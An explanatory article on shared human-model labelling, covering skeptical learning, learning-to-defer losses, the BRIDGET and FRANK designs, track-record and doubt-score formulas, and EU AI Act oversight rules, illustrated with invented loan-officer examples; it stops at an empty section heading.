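# Shared labelling between people and models: challenges, overrides and the role of a supervisor

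## What shared labelling is and who takes part

Shared labelling is an arrangement in which a person and a machine-learning model both judge the same cases, and one decision per case goes on record. The person might be a loan officer, a junior doctor reading scans, or someone paid to tag pictures. The model learns from the person's decisions as the work goes on. When the two eventually disagree, somebody has to settle which decision stands. Often a third party, such as a credit manager or a senior physician, also has a say. Computer scientists usually treat shared labelling as a form of hybrid decision-making.

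### A loan officer and a model

A loan officer at a small bank reads an application listing the applicant's income, existing debts and years in their present job, and marks it "approve" or "refuse". That mark is a label, which is information that someone or something attaches to a case to say what it is or what should happen to it. Labels can also come from sources other than a person's judgement. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations for medical data, also lists instrument readings, the output of other algorithms, and stand-in measures, such as the cost of a patient's care used in place of the patient's need for it. It warns that all of them can carry bias.

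A classifier is a program that takes the facts of a case and returns a label. Most classifiers also return a confidence score for each possible label, a number between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. For one application the model might give 0.8 to "approve" and 0.2 to "refuse", so its prediction is "approve". The 0.8 can be read as "right four times out of five" only if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, points out that ordinary training ignores this check and forces the model to always answer, which gives a false impression of confidence. A model trained on 300 salaried applicants will still produce a score for the first self-employed one, and the score may well be high. Uncertainty that comes from having seen too few relevant cases is called epistemic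 uncertainty, and a confidence score is a poor guide to it.

Once the officer has dealt with an application, its facts and label join the training data and the model learns from them, a step called retraining. *Skeptical Learning* (2022), which describes a labelling system for mobile phones, allows the model to be either fitted again from scratch on all the data collected so far or adjusted slightly for the new case. Both methods use the final label, which is the one on record after any objection, rule or expert opinion has taken effect.

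The final label may be wrong. The correct label is called the ground truth, and label noise is the share of recorded labels that differ from it. If 30 of the officer's 200 final labels are wrong, the label noise is 15 percent. The 2021 study *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that label noise averaged at least 3.3 percent across ten datasets that researchers routinely use to compare models.

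### Three parties, four powers

The officer in this example is the user, the person who labels each case first. The model is the classifier that predicts a label for the same case. The officer may also have a supervisor. *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* (Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia, 2025) describes two possible jobs for the supervisor, enforcing policy and acting as a senior expert. A credit manager who insists that nobody with an open bankruptcy gets a loan is enforcing policy. One who takes over the files that the officer cannot make sense of is acting as a senior expert, and plenty of managers do both.

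Each party can take some of four actions: propose, challenge, veto and override. Proposing means putting forward a label, which the officer and the model both do for every application. Challenging means asking the officer to reconsider. For example, if the officer marks "approve" and the model predicts "refuse", a message on the screen asks whether the officer wants to change the mark. A challenge does not change the label by itself, and the officer has the right to veto it by keeping the original label. Overriding means replacing another party's label with one's own, whether or not that party agrees.

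These powers can coexist as long as it is clear whom each one binds. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti, 2024) describes a design called BRIDGET, in which the user starts in command with a full veto, so the model can only propose and challenge. In FRANK, the system with a supervisor, the user can also veto the model's suggestions but must follow the supervisor's rules. If policy forbids the loan, it overrides the officer's "approve", even though the officer has a veto over the model.

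A human override can make a decision better or worse, though people tend to assume it will be better. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) tests that assumption on worked lending scenarios in which a human lender reviews the predictions that the model marks as uncertain. The lender may grant a loan that the model would have refused, perhaps because the lender understands the circumstances of a group that the data barely cover. The lender may also refuse a loan that the model would have granted. If those refusals correlate with a protected characteristic such as sex or race, the review leaves the affected group worse off than the model alone would have.

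Shared labelling is part of a larger field, which Punzi and colleagues sort by how closely person and machine work together. They use the example of a dermatologist looking for melanoma. Under human oversight, the model gives a verdict on an image and the dermatologist accepts or rejects it. Under learning to abstain, an algorithm decides which images the model handles and which it leaves alone. This category includes learning to defer, where the algorithm also considers how well the dermatologist does on similar images. Under learning together, the dermatologist and the model exchange corrections and explanations, and the model changes in response. Most of what concerns the loan officer falls under learning together, in particular skeptical learning, in which the model learns from the user's labels and challenges those that look wrong.

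### From phones to hospitals, courts and banks

Skeptical learning began with students reporting on their own behaviour through a phone app. In *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a system that compared the students' labels with its own predictions on a common scale of confidence. The 2022 paper details one such study, in which 72 students at the University of Trento received questions every half hour for a week about what they were doing, where they were and who was with them. The researchers worked out the true locations separately, using maps of the university's buildings and, for each student's home, the place where the phone spent most of the night. Only 21.6 percent of the students got their own location wrong in fewer than 10 percent of their labels.

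*Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) attributes such mistakes to inattention, misunderstanding of the question, and a wish to give the answer that looks good.

The other source of shared labelling is decision support in medicine and the courts, where, as Mazzoni and colleagues note, institutions have mostly kept a person in charge and used models as an aid. Lending is a natural next step. TANGO, a research project that helped fund BRIDGET, has four test cases, one of which involves loan officers and applicants, according to FBK, an Italian research institute.

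Phones and loans pose quite different labelling problems, even though the same terms are used for both. A student is the best available source on whether she is in the library, and a satellite fix can support her answer. A loan officer has no such knowledge of whether a stranger will repay, and no sensor records it. Giving the user the last word is therefore an obvious choice for phones but needs justification for loans.

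### Error, inconsistency and bias

A person's labels can go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies. Random error is a slip without a pattern, such as when the officer reads 45 as 15 and approves. Inconsistency means treating a case differently from a similar past case without a relevant reason. Systematic bias means consistently judging a group less favourably.

People naturally think of a consistent officer as fair. The six applications below are invented, and the applicants differ only in sex and in the share of their income that would go on debt repayments.

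| Applicant | Sex | Repayments as share of income | Officer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 25% | Approve |
| B | Woman | 25% | Approve |
| C | Man | 35% | Approve |
| D | Woman | 35% | Refuse |
| E | Man | 45% | Refuse |
| F | Woman | 45% | Refuse |

This officer consistently applies one rule, which is to approve men below 40 percent and women below 30. If D's file comes back next month, the officer will refuse it again. But C and D have the same finances and get opposite answers, and two of the three men get a loan compared with one of the three women. If everyone below 40 percent would repay and nobody above it would, D's label is the only wrong one, so the label noise is one in six and all of it is in the women's labels.

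Suppose the officer approves a seventh application, from a woman at 35 percent. The new label is correct but inconsistent with the officer's past decisions. A model trained on the first six would predict "refuse" and issue a challenge, and an officer who gave way would become more consistent but also more biased. Checks for consistency can therefore conflict with checks for fairness, and a designer needs to include both.

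Inconsistency and bias both occur among real loan officers. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied loan reviews, asylum rulings and baseball umpires' calls. In all three, a decision one way made the opposite decision more likely on the next case, regardless of merit. They attribute this to people underestimating how often streaks happen by chance, so that after several approvals a refusal feels due. The effect was stronger among less experienced decision-makers and after longer streaks. Someone checking a single loan application would not find the cause in it, because the cause is the decision on the previous application.

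In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2023) tested for bias by giving 334 Turkish loan officers real applications and randomly varying the applicant's sex. Approval rates were the same for men and women, but the officers were 26 percent more likely to demand a guarantor when the application carried a woman's name. An auditor who looked only at approvals and refusals would have missed this unequal treatment because it was in the conditions of the loan. A system that does not record those conditions as labels cannot check them.

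### Why the correct label is often missing

All of this is harder because the bank can't always look up the right answer. It can eventually see whether an approved borrower repays, but it can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Medicine has a similar problem, since a label based on the final diagnosis exists only for patients who had the test.

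Of the six applications, the bank will only ever learn the outcomes of A, B and C. All three repay, so the officer's record looks flawless. The officer's one mistake was refusing D, and it doesn't show in the record because D never got the loan.

Retraining can make the gap worse. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes an applicant with no credit history who is denied a loan because the model predicts a low chance of repayment. Without a loan, the applicant builds no repayment record, so the next version of the model has no more information about them than the last. Retraining on only the accepted cases does not solve this. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the accepted cases are all successes, and retraining on them raises the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed because the data contain no failures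 that would lower it.

Statisticians have partial remedies. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes methods for estimating how a new system would perform when all the data come from the decision process it is meant to improve. Bias in the labels is harder to detect. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) argues that observational records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or caused by biased labelling. Distinguishing the two may take a planned experiment, like the one Brock and De Haas ran.

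### What the model picks up from the user

When the ground truth is unavailable, the user's final decision usually takes its place. Mazzoni and colleagues state that the final decision acts as the ground truth in skeptical learning, and that BRIDGET trains its model to mimic the user closely. "Accuracy" then means agreement with the officer. A model that learned the officer's rule from the six applications would score six out of six against the final labels but five out of six against the truth.

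Random slips do the least harm, because some learning methods average over many cases and tolerate some noise. Biases and habits do more harm because they are regular patterns, which a classifier is built to find. In the Trento phone data, the least reliable students tended to answer "Home" or "University" wherever they were. *Skeptical Learning* reports that a model trained on their answers without ever challenging them predicted those two places far too often.

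The same happens with bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated bank whose repayment records understate the creditworthiness of one sex. As the distortion grew, the model's accuracy on true creditworthiness fell steadily, because nothing in its training data showed which labels were distorted. Leaving sex out of the model's inputs helped, but in that simulation the distortion was the only link between sex and the recorded label. A real loan file may hold other facts that correlate with sex, such as part-time work, and a model can learn the officer's bias through those.

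## Choosing who has the last word

A model will not challenge mistakes it has learned from the officer, and its own mistakes may lead it to challenge correct labels. The designer therefore has to decide whose label is final when the two disagree. The user can decide every case, with the model only raising challenges. The model can decide most cases and pass the hard ones to a person. Or a third party can settle disagreements, either in person or through a rule written in advance.

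### What speaks for each arrangement

Leaving the last word with the user makes most sense when the user knows things that are missing from the data, as the students with the phones did. A loan officer may be in that position too, after speaking to the applicant's employer. Giving the user the last word also means that one identifiable person has read the file and can answer for the decision. But it takes time, because the officer has to read all 1,000 applications, even the easy ones, and then deal with the challenges.

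Letting the model decide saves most of that time. According to Mazzoni and colleagues, skeptical learning starts by assuming that an expert is in charge but sometimes gets confused, while learning to defer assigns a penalty to every question to the user and aims to keep that penalty low. If the model decides 800 of the 1,000 applications, the officer reads 200. But nobody has looked at the other 800, so the bank has to answer for them as an institution, and a mistake that the model makes with high confidence reaches the applicant without review.

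When the person comes in also matters. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes between handing a case to a person instead of the model and having a person review the model's output afterwards. Reviewers see the model's answer before they decide, which can distort their judgement. In *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) warns that some reviewers accept whatever the system suggests and others reject it on principle.

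A rule applies equally to every applicant and takes almost no time per case. It suits matters where law or policy leaves no room for judgement, such as the open bankruptcy, but works badly in unforeseen circumstances. The supervisor who wrote the rule is responsible for it. A senior colleague who breaks ties can consider the details of each case, but their time probably costs more than the officer's.

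### When a right to challenge helps

Suppose the officer labels 75 percent of applications correctly and the model 80 percent. Suppose also that there are only two labels, that the officer's and model's errors are independent, and that the model challenges every disagreement. Out of 100 applications, both are right on 60 (0.75 × 0.80) and both are wrong on 5 (0.25 × 0.20). The model challenges the other 35, correctly on the 20 where only the model is right and incorrectly on the 15 where only the officer is right.

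Let *a* be the share of correct challenges that the officer accepts and *b* the share of incorrect ones. Accepting a correct challenge repairs a label, and accepting an incorrect one spoils a label, so

final accuracy = 0.75 + 0.20*a* − 0.15*b*

| How the officer responds | *a* | *b* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every challenge | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Accepts most correct challenges and few incorrect ones | 0.7 | 0.2 | 86% |
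| Gives way more often to incorrect challenges | 0.4 | 0.6 | 74% |

The officer who accepts every challenge ends up with the model's labels, so the bank gains no accuracy by paying someone to read every file. The selective officer is more accurate than either the model or the officer working alone. The officer who finds the wrong challenges more convincing would be more accurate without the model. Even an officer who judged every challenge correctly would reach only 95 percent accuracy, because the model raises no challenge on the 5 files that both get wrong.

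For a user with accuracy *p* and a model with accuracy *q*, the formula becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* × *a* − *p*(1 − *q*) × *b*. Challenges raise accuracy when *a*/*b* is greater than *p*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *p*)*q*). In the example that threshold is 0.75, so even an officer who decides each challenge by coin toss becomes slightly more accurate, reaching 77.5 percent. If the officer is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 2.25, and deciding by coin toss lowers accuracy from 90 percent to 85 percent. A model less accurate than its user should therefore challenge only where there are particular grounds for doubt.

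Assuming independent errors is optimistic here, because a model that trains on the officer's final labels tends to pick up the officer's mistakes. If both accuracies stay the same but the two parties are wrong together on 15 files instead of 5, correct challenges drop from 20 to 10 and incorrect ones from 15 to 5. The selective officer then reaches 81 percent accuracy, and the ceiling is 85 percent.

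A designer who doubts that officers can judge challenges to their own labels could send the disagreements to somebody else. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies this scheme, in which a label stands if the person and the machine agree, and a second person decides if they don't. If the second officer is also right 75 percent of the time and makes errors independently of the others, accuracy is 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.75, or about 86 percent. That matches the selective officer and takes 135 readings per 100 files. A majority vote among three such officers, with the third reading only when the other two disagree, reaches 84 percent and takes about 238 readings. In the study's empirical comparisons, the scheme beat a human majority vote by up to 10 percentage points and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human choices. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as the vote only if the machine is as good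 as the people.

### How learning to defer works

In the setups described so far, a person reads every file. Learning to defer removes that requirement by adding a second component, the rejector, to the classifier. For each case, the rejector determines whether the classifier's label is kept or the case goes to a person, called the expert in this literature.

Both components train on a joint loss, which counts one error for each wrong final label, whoever gave it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write it as

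L(*h*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) · 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*} ]

Here *x* stands for the facts of the case, *y* for the correct label, *h*(*x*) for the classifier's label and *m* for the expert's. The rejector's output *r*(*x*) is 0 if the case stays with the classifier and 1 if it goes to the expert. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over all cases.

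The loss is lowest when the rejector sends the expert exactly those cases where the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Suppose a model and an officer assess 100 applications, 80 from salaried applicants and 20 from self-employed ones. On the salaried applications, the model is right 90 percent of the time and the officer 80 percent. On the self-employed ones, the model is right 60 percent of the time and the officer 75 percent. The model alone gets 84 right and the officer alone gets 79. If the officer handles only the self-employed applications and the model handles the rest, they get 87 right, and the officer reads only a fifth of the applications.

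A simpler system would send the officer every application on which the model has low confidence, whether or not the officer is more accurate on those cases. If the officer were right on only 55 percent of the self-employed applicants, that system would get 83 applications right, one fewer than the model alone.

The calculation can also include the officer's time. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the field's aim as reducing a loss that combines prediction errors with a penalty for human intervention. If the bank counts each file the officer reads as 0.2 of an error, the officer's 75 percent accuracy on the self-employed falls to an effective 55 percent. That is below the model's 60 percent, so those files stay with the model.

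### Training the deferral rule

Counting errors makes a poor training target. A label is either right or wrong, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and gives the training procedure no direction to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The one that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020 treats "defer" as an extra label. For a loan, the network produces three scores, for "approve", "refuse" and "defer", and a standard formula called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss for one training case is

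−log(share of the correct label) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log(share of "defer")

The first term shrinks as the correct label's share grows. The second term counts only in cases the expert got right, so only those cases push up the share of "defer".

Suppose a large batch of self-employed applications all look the same to the model. The right answer is "approve" for 60 percent of them, and the officer, who knows more than the file contains, is right on 75 percent. The average loss is lowest when the model's shares for "approve", "reject" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.60 to 0.40 to 0.75, or about 34, 23 and 43 percent. "Defer" has the largest share, so these files go to the officer, which is correct because the officer is right more often than the model would be if it approved them all. A surrogate loss is called consistent if minimising it also minimises the original error count.

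Training needs the facts of each past case, the correct label and the expert's label. The bank has no correct label for refused applicants. Using the officer's final decision instead, as skeptical learning does, would break the method because the expert's label would always match the "correct" one. The officer would appear infallible, and the rejector would learn to pass every case to the officer.

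### The method since 2020

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to Chow in 1957. Madras and colleagues added a human expert in 2018 and, according to Mou and colleagues, showed that accounting for the expert's strengths and biases could improve both accuracy and fairness compared with a fixed rule for declining. Mozannar and Sontag then developed the first consistent surrogate loss for training such systems.

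Much of the later theory extends that guarantee. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Mao and colleagues as the most general known. That result covers multiple experts and two-stage training, in which an existing classifier stays fixed and only the deferral function is trained. A bank with an approved credit model could thus add deferral without retraining the model.

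*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) drops the extra "defer" label. It estimates the probability of each label and the accuracy of each expert separately, then compares them, which should make it easier for an auditor to see why a file went to one officer and not another. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a pool of experts that changes over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) has the system choose what advice to send with the case.

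Most of these methods assume that an expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70 percent in the late morning. Their system gives the rejector a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct, so that the rejector can leave more cases to the model when the expert tires.

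The researchers first tested the new rejector on sorting small pictures, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session in the same way as that of three real annotators. Over sequences of 50 pictures, it raised final accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 percent for the annotator whose work deteriorated most sharply, and by about one point for the steadiest. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers from each annotator, the last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Withholding all feedback about whether the expert was correct lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning when in a session a particular annotator's accuracy usually drops, which a system could not know about a new employee.

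A second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The average score rose from 0.792 to 0.836, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had amplified the fatigue to make differences between the methods visible, so the gain on a real ward may well be smaller. Nobody in either test worked with the system. The replayed answers come closest to real behaviour, but the annotators gave them without knowing that a machine would later choose which ones to use.

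### BRIDGET, step by step

BRIDGET alternates between two phases, so neither the user nor the model permanently has the last word. The first phase, a form of skeptical learning, puts the user in command. The model challenges a user's label that differs from its own only if its doubt exceeds a set threshold, and the user can ask for an explanation before answering. BRIDGET also keeps a track record for each party and each label, giving older cases less weight, so the model's early mistakes gradually stop counting against it.

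After every case the system checks whether the model could take over. Mazzoni and colleagues set three conditions, all of which must hold:

- the user-led phase has covered more than a set number of cases;
- the model's average track record is above a set threshold;
- the user agrees to put the model in charge.

The track record is the weak condition, because it measures the model's agreement with the officer's final labels. A model that had copied the officer's stricter limit for women would get a perfect score. A close copy of the officer also cannot add much that the officer lacks. Learning to defer improves accuracy because the two parties are good at different cases, whereas BRIDGET's handover mainly saves time. The handover does not involve the supervisor, so a bank that wants the credit manager's consent would have to add a fourth condition.

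Once in command, the model computes its "belief" in each prediction by multiplying its confidence by its recent track record for that label. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a track record of 0.8 give a belief of 0.72. If the belief falls below a threshold β, which the user sets, the case goes to the officer, who may also see a few similar cases on which the model is just as unsure. The officer's label is then final, and the model does not challenge it.

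The officer still spot-checks a random share of the cases above the threshold, which guards against trusting the model too much. For each one, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below β, the model's label stands, and otherwise the officer decides. With β at 0.7, the officer checks about 30 percent of the model's confident cases.

Because β serves both purposes, raising it sends the officer more low-confidence cases but fewer spot checks. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases fall below a β of 0.7. The officer then gets those 200 plus about 240 spot checks. If a cautious officer raises β to 0.9 and 500 cases now fall below it, only about 50 of the remaining 500 get a spot check, which removes most of the protection against confident mistakes. Separate settings for the threshold and the spot checks would solve this. The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its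 text. It passes the belief itself, rather than β, to the random check, which would make spot checks rarest where the model is most confident.

BRIDGET alerts the user when it has sent back more than a set number of cases because of low belief, or when the model's average track record drops below a threshold. Either may mean that the applications have changed since the handover. The user can then choose whether to take command again.

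During the model-led phase, the track record and the model update only on cases that the officer has labelled, which are harder than average. Suppose the model agrees with the officer on 60 percent of the 200 low-belief cases and 95 percent of the 800 confident ones. Agreement would be 88 percent over all 1,000 cases but only 79 percent over the 440 that the officer sees, so a threshold of 85 percent would trigger the alarm although nothing had gone wrong. Counting each spot check as 1/0.3 cases, to represent the confident cases that nobody checked, brings the figure back to 88 percent.

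Spot checks would also be useful in learning to defer. Mou and colleagues point out that a system which rarely consults a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered, and they suggest passing the expert an occasional case to find out.

The 2024 paper on BRIDGET contains no experiments. A master's thesis at the University of Pisa, *BRIDGET* (2026), has since implemented the design and tested it on benchmark datasets alongside current deferral methods. It also added limits on the user's workload to address fatigue. Its experts were synthetic, so the tests cannot show whether a real officer would agree to the handover at a sensible moment or stay attentive during spot checks.

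### What EU law requires

European Union law narrows the choice. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by activemind.legal, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives the starting dates, as amended in 2026. They are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are made by automated processing alone. Barot lists the exceptions as consent,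 necessity for a contract, and explicit legal permission. Changes to the GDPR are under discussion, but according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed only their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, so the existing text still applies in December. An officer with a veto over the model's challenges satisfies the override requirement, at least on paper. A model that refuses loans without anyone reading the file needs one of the Article 22 exceptions. This applies to BRIDGET whenever the model is in command and does not call the officer back.

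## Deciding when the model should question a label

A model that uses skeptical learning estimates how reliable each party's label is and, when the labels disagree, objects only if the comparison passes a threshold. Zeni and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. Zhang, Passerini and Giunchiglia developed it further in *Dealing with Mislabeling via Interactive Machine Learning* (2020), and *Skeptical Learning* gave the fullest account in 2022.

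### Train, refine and regime

The 2022 algorithm keeps a track record between 0 and 1 for the user and the model on each label. The user starts at 1 and the model at 0. After that, each record is a running average of how often that party's label matched the final one. The system calculates the model's confidence in a prediction by multiplying its track record for that label by the classifier's score. If the classifier gives "home" a score of 0.6 and the model's track record for "home" is 0.5, the model's confidence is 0.3.

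The system starts in train mode, where it prompts the user for a label at every interval, accepts every answer and retrains on it. In refine mode the user still labels everything, but the system compares each label with the model's prediction and may challenge it. In regime mode the model labels most cases alone. The system prompts the user only when the model's confidence is low, and it can challenge those answers too.

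A single threshold, θ, controls all of this, and the researchers set it to 0.2. Refine mode therefore begins once the model is confident enough to contradict the user on more than 20 percent of past cases. Regime mode begins once the model's confidence has been 0.2 or lower on at most 20 percent of past cases. Because θ also determines how confident the model must be to challenge the user, raising it to get fewer challenges also leads to more questions in regime mode.

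According to the paper, the user would decide when to change modes in everyday use. A loan officer who has to read every file would stay in refine mode, because regime mode leaves most decisions to the model.

### What counts as a conflict

Two different labels do not always contradict each other. If a student answers "vehicle" and the model predicts "bus", both can be right. The system therefore uses a hierarchy of labels in which "vehicle" is above "bus". When one label includes the other, the system records the more general one and does not challenge the student.

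If the student answers "on foot" and the model predicts "train", the system moves up the hierarchy from "train" to "in vehicle" and compares that label with "on foot". Both belong to "on the move". The system can't compare "train" with "on foot" directly, because the classifier's scores add up to 1 only among labels with the same parent.

This treatment could cause trouble at a bank, because "approve with a guarantor" is a kind of "approve". If the officer demands a guarantor and the model predicts a plain approval, the system would record "approve" without a challenge, and the training data would omit the guarantor requirement. Brock and De Haas found unequal treatment of women in guarantor requirements, so a bank should list the two kinds of approval as separate, conflicting labels.

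When the labels do conflict, the system issues a challenge if

model's track record × classifier's score for the model's label > θ × user's track record for the user's label

With θ at 0.2 and a perfect user record, the model needs a confidence above 0.2 to challenge a label. This threshold is low when there are only two labels, because the predicted label always scores at least 0.5. Any model with a track record above 0.4 would then challenge the user's label every time they disagree.

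If the model doesn't meet the threshold for a challenge, the user's label becomes final and the model retrains on it. If the model challenges the label, the user can keep it, accept the model's label, or give a third one, which may be vaguer than the original. The system treats this second answer as final, on the assumption that the user is cooperative and makes honest mistakes.

### Results from the student data

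The researchers collected the Trento phone data before testing the algorithm on it. They chose the 72 students from 312 candidates, and the students answered 17,207 of the 27,111 questions they were sent.

The classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and tolerate some label noise. The researchers compared skeptical learning with three alternatives: never challenging the student, challenging every answer, and discarding every case where the student's and model's labels differed. They held out the latest 15 percent of each student's data for testing. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's predictions of a label that are correct with the share of cases deserving that label that the model finds.

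Skeptical learning beat the version that never challenged an answer. The advantage was modest for careful students and reached 0.20 on the F1 scale for those with more than 25 percent wrong labels. Challenging every answer gave the best F1 scores, and discarding the conflicts did worst. Skeptical learning came reasonably close to the best scores with 13 percent as many challenges for the most careful group and 23 percent for the least careful.

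Most of the improvement was in places the students seldom reported. The table gives the share of all test cases that the model correctly placed in each category.

| Students' wrong labels | Category | Never challenging | Skeptical learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25% | On the move | 2.64% | 10.96% |
| 10 to 25% | Other location | 1.52% | 5.69% |
| More than 25% | On the move | 6.63% | 14.70% |
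| More than 25% | Other location | 0.62% | 8.28% |

The students really made the original mistakes, but the program simulated their replies to the challenges by always supplying the true location. The results therefore show that the algorithm picks useful labels to challenge, provided that people always correct themselves. A student who doesn't remember where she was would answer less accurately.

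The benefit also depends on the user. According to Bontempelli and colleagues, the 2019 paper described four typical users. Skeptical learning helped considerably with inattentive and predictable users, made no difference with reliable ones, and failed to learn with "tricky" ones.

### The doubt score

Later systems changed the comparison. FRANK and BRIDGET calculate a doubt score, which also takes into account how plausible the model finds the user's label. Mazzoni and colleagues define it as

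doubt = *c*(model's label) × *t*(model) − *c*(user's label) × *t*(user)

Here *c* is the model's confidence score for a label, and *t* is a party's track record for the label it proposed. The model challenges the user if the doubt score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the officer marks an application "approve" and the model predicts "refuse", with scores of 0.8 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "approve". In the past, 90 percent of the model's "refuse" predictions became final, as did 70 percent of the officer's "approve" marks. The doubt score is

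0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.72 − 0.14 = 0.58

If the bank has set the threshold at 0.05, the officer gets a challenge.

Including the model's score for the user's label matters when the model gives two labels similar scores. Suppose a bank's model scores "approve" at 0.42, "refuse" at 0.40 and "refer to manager" at 0.18, and the officer chooses "refuse". If both track records are 0.9, the doubt score is 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.02, and the model does not challenge the officer. Under the 2022 rule with θ at 0.2, the model would issue a challenge because 0.42 × 0.9 = 0.38 is greater than 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

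The track records matter when one party has done much worse than the other. *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (Teso and Vergari, 2022) describes the more common measure, the model's probability for its own label minus its probability for the user's. For the application scored 0.8 and 0.2, that difference is 0.6 however badly the model has performed. If 20 percent of the model's "refuse" predictions had become final, against 95 percent of the officer's "approve" marks, the doubt score would be 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03, and the model would not question the label.

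With a threshold of 0.05, the model still challenges the officer in most disagreements. If there are two labels and both track records are 0.9, it challenges whenever its confidence is above about 0.53. If the officer has a perfect record and the model's is 0.8, its confidence must be above about 0.58. A bank that wants challenges only when the model has strong grounds should set the threshold much higher. With a threshold of 0.5 and the original records of 0.9 and 0.7, the model would need a confidence above 0.75.

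Both confidence figures in the score come from the model, and the officer's own certainty is not included. An officer who has just spoken to the applicant's employer therefore gets the same challenge as one who guessed.

### Track records that the user controls

Both track records measure agreement with the final label, which the user decides. An officer who rejects every challenge therefore keeps a perfect record, even if their labels are wrong.

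In a hypothetical example, two officers each label the same 100 applications, marking 70 "approve" and 30 "refuse". The model predicts "refuse" for the 30 refusals and for 10 of the approvals. It challenges those 10 approvals and is right each time. Officer A accepts every challenge, while officer B accepts none.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final labels among the 10 | 10 | 0 |
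| Model's record for "refuse" | 40/40 = 1.00 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Officer's record for "approve" | 60/70 = 0.86 | 70/70 = 1.00 |
| Doubt score for the next dispute, if the model gives "refuse" 0.55 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The next time the model slightly favours "refuse", it will challenge officer A, who listens, but not officer B. The records would be the same if officer B had been right to reject all 10 challenges, so a high user record can mean either good judgement or stubbornness.

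Retraining makes the problem worse, because the model also learns from officer B's 10 wrong labels and becomes less likely to predict "refuse" for similar applicants. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) warns that one wrong label can make a model accept similar mistakes nearby, and uses counter-examples to find such old mistakes.

The circularity does limited damage for phone users, since a student usually knows where she is. But a bank needs track records that its loan officers can't control. It could have a second officer label a random sample of disputed files without seeing the first officer's or the model's answer, and calculate both track records from that sample. Repayment data would help only with approved loans.

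BRIDGET's fading track record addresses a different weakness, the lasting effect of the model's early mistakes. Suppose the model has predicted "refuse" five times, and the final labels contradicted the first two predictions and matched the last three. The plain record is 3/5, or 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 from oldest to newest, the fading record is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8.

To get that result, a programmer has to depart from the printed formula. Mazzoni and colleagues describe a track record in words as the share of a party's proposals of a label that became final, but their formulas divide by the number of all past cases, whatever label the party proposed. In the example, that gives 2.4/5, or 0.48, even with no other cases. With 50 cases in all, it would give about 0.05. A model that rarely predicts "refuse" would therefore have a very low track record for that label and would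 almost never challenge an approval.

Fading does not remove the circularity, because officer B's record is 1 under any set of weights. It may even speed up the effect, because recent refusals count most. An officer who refused challenges out of irritation one afternoon would quickly lower the model's record and suppress later challenges.

### The Gaussian-process version

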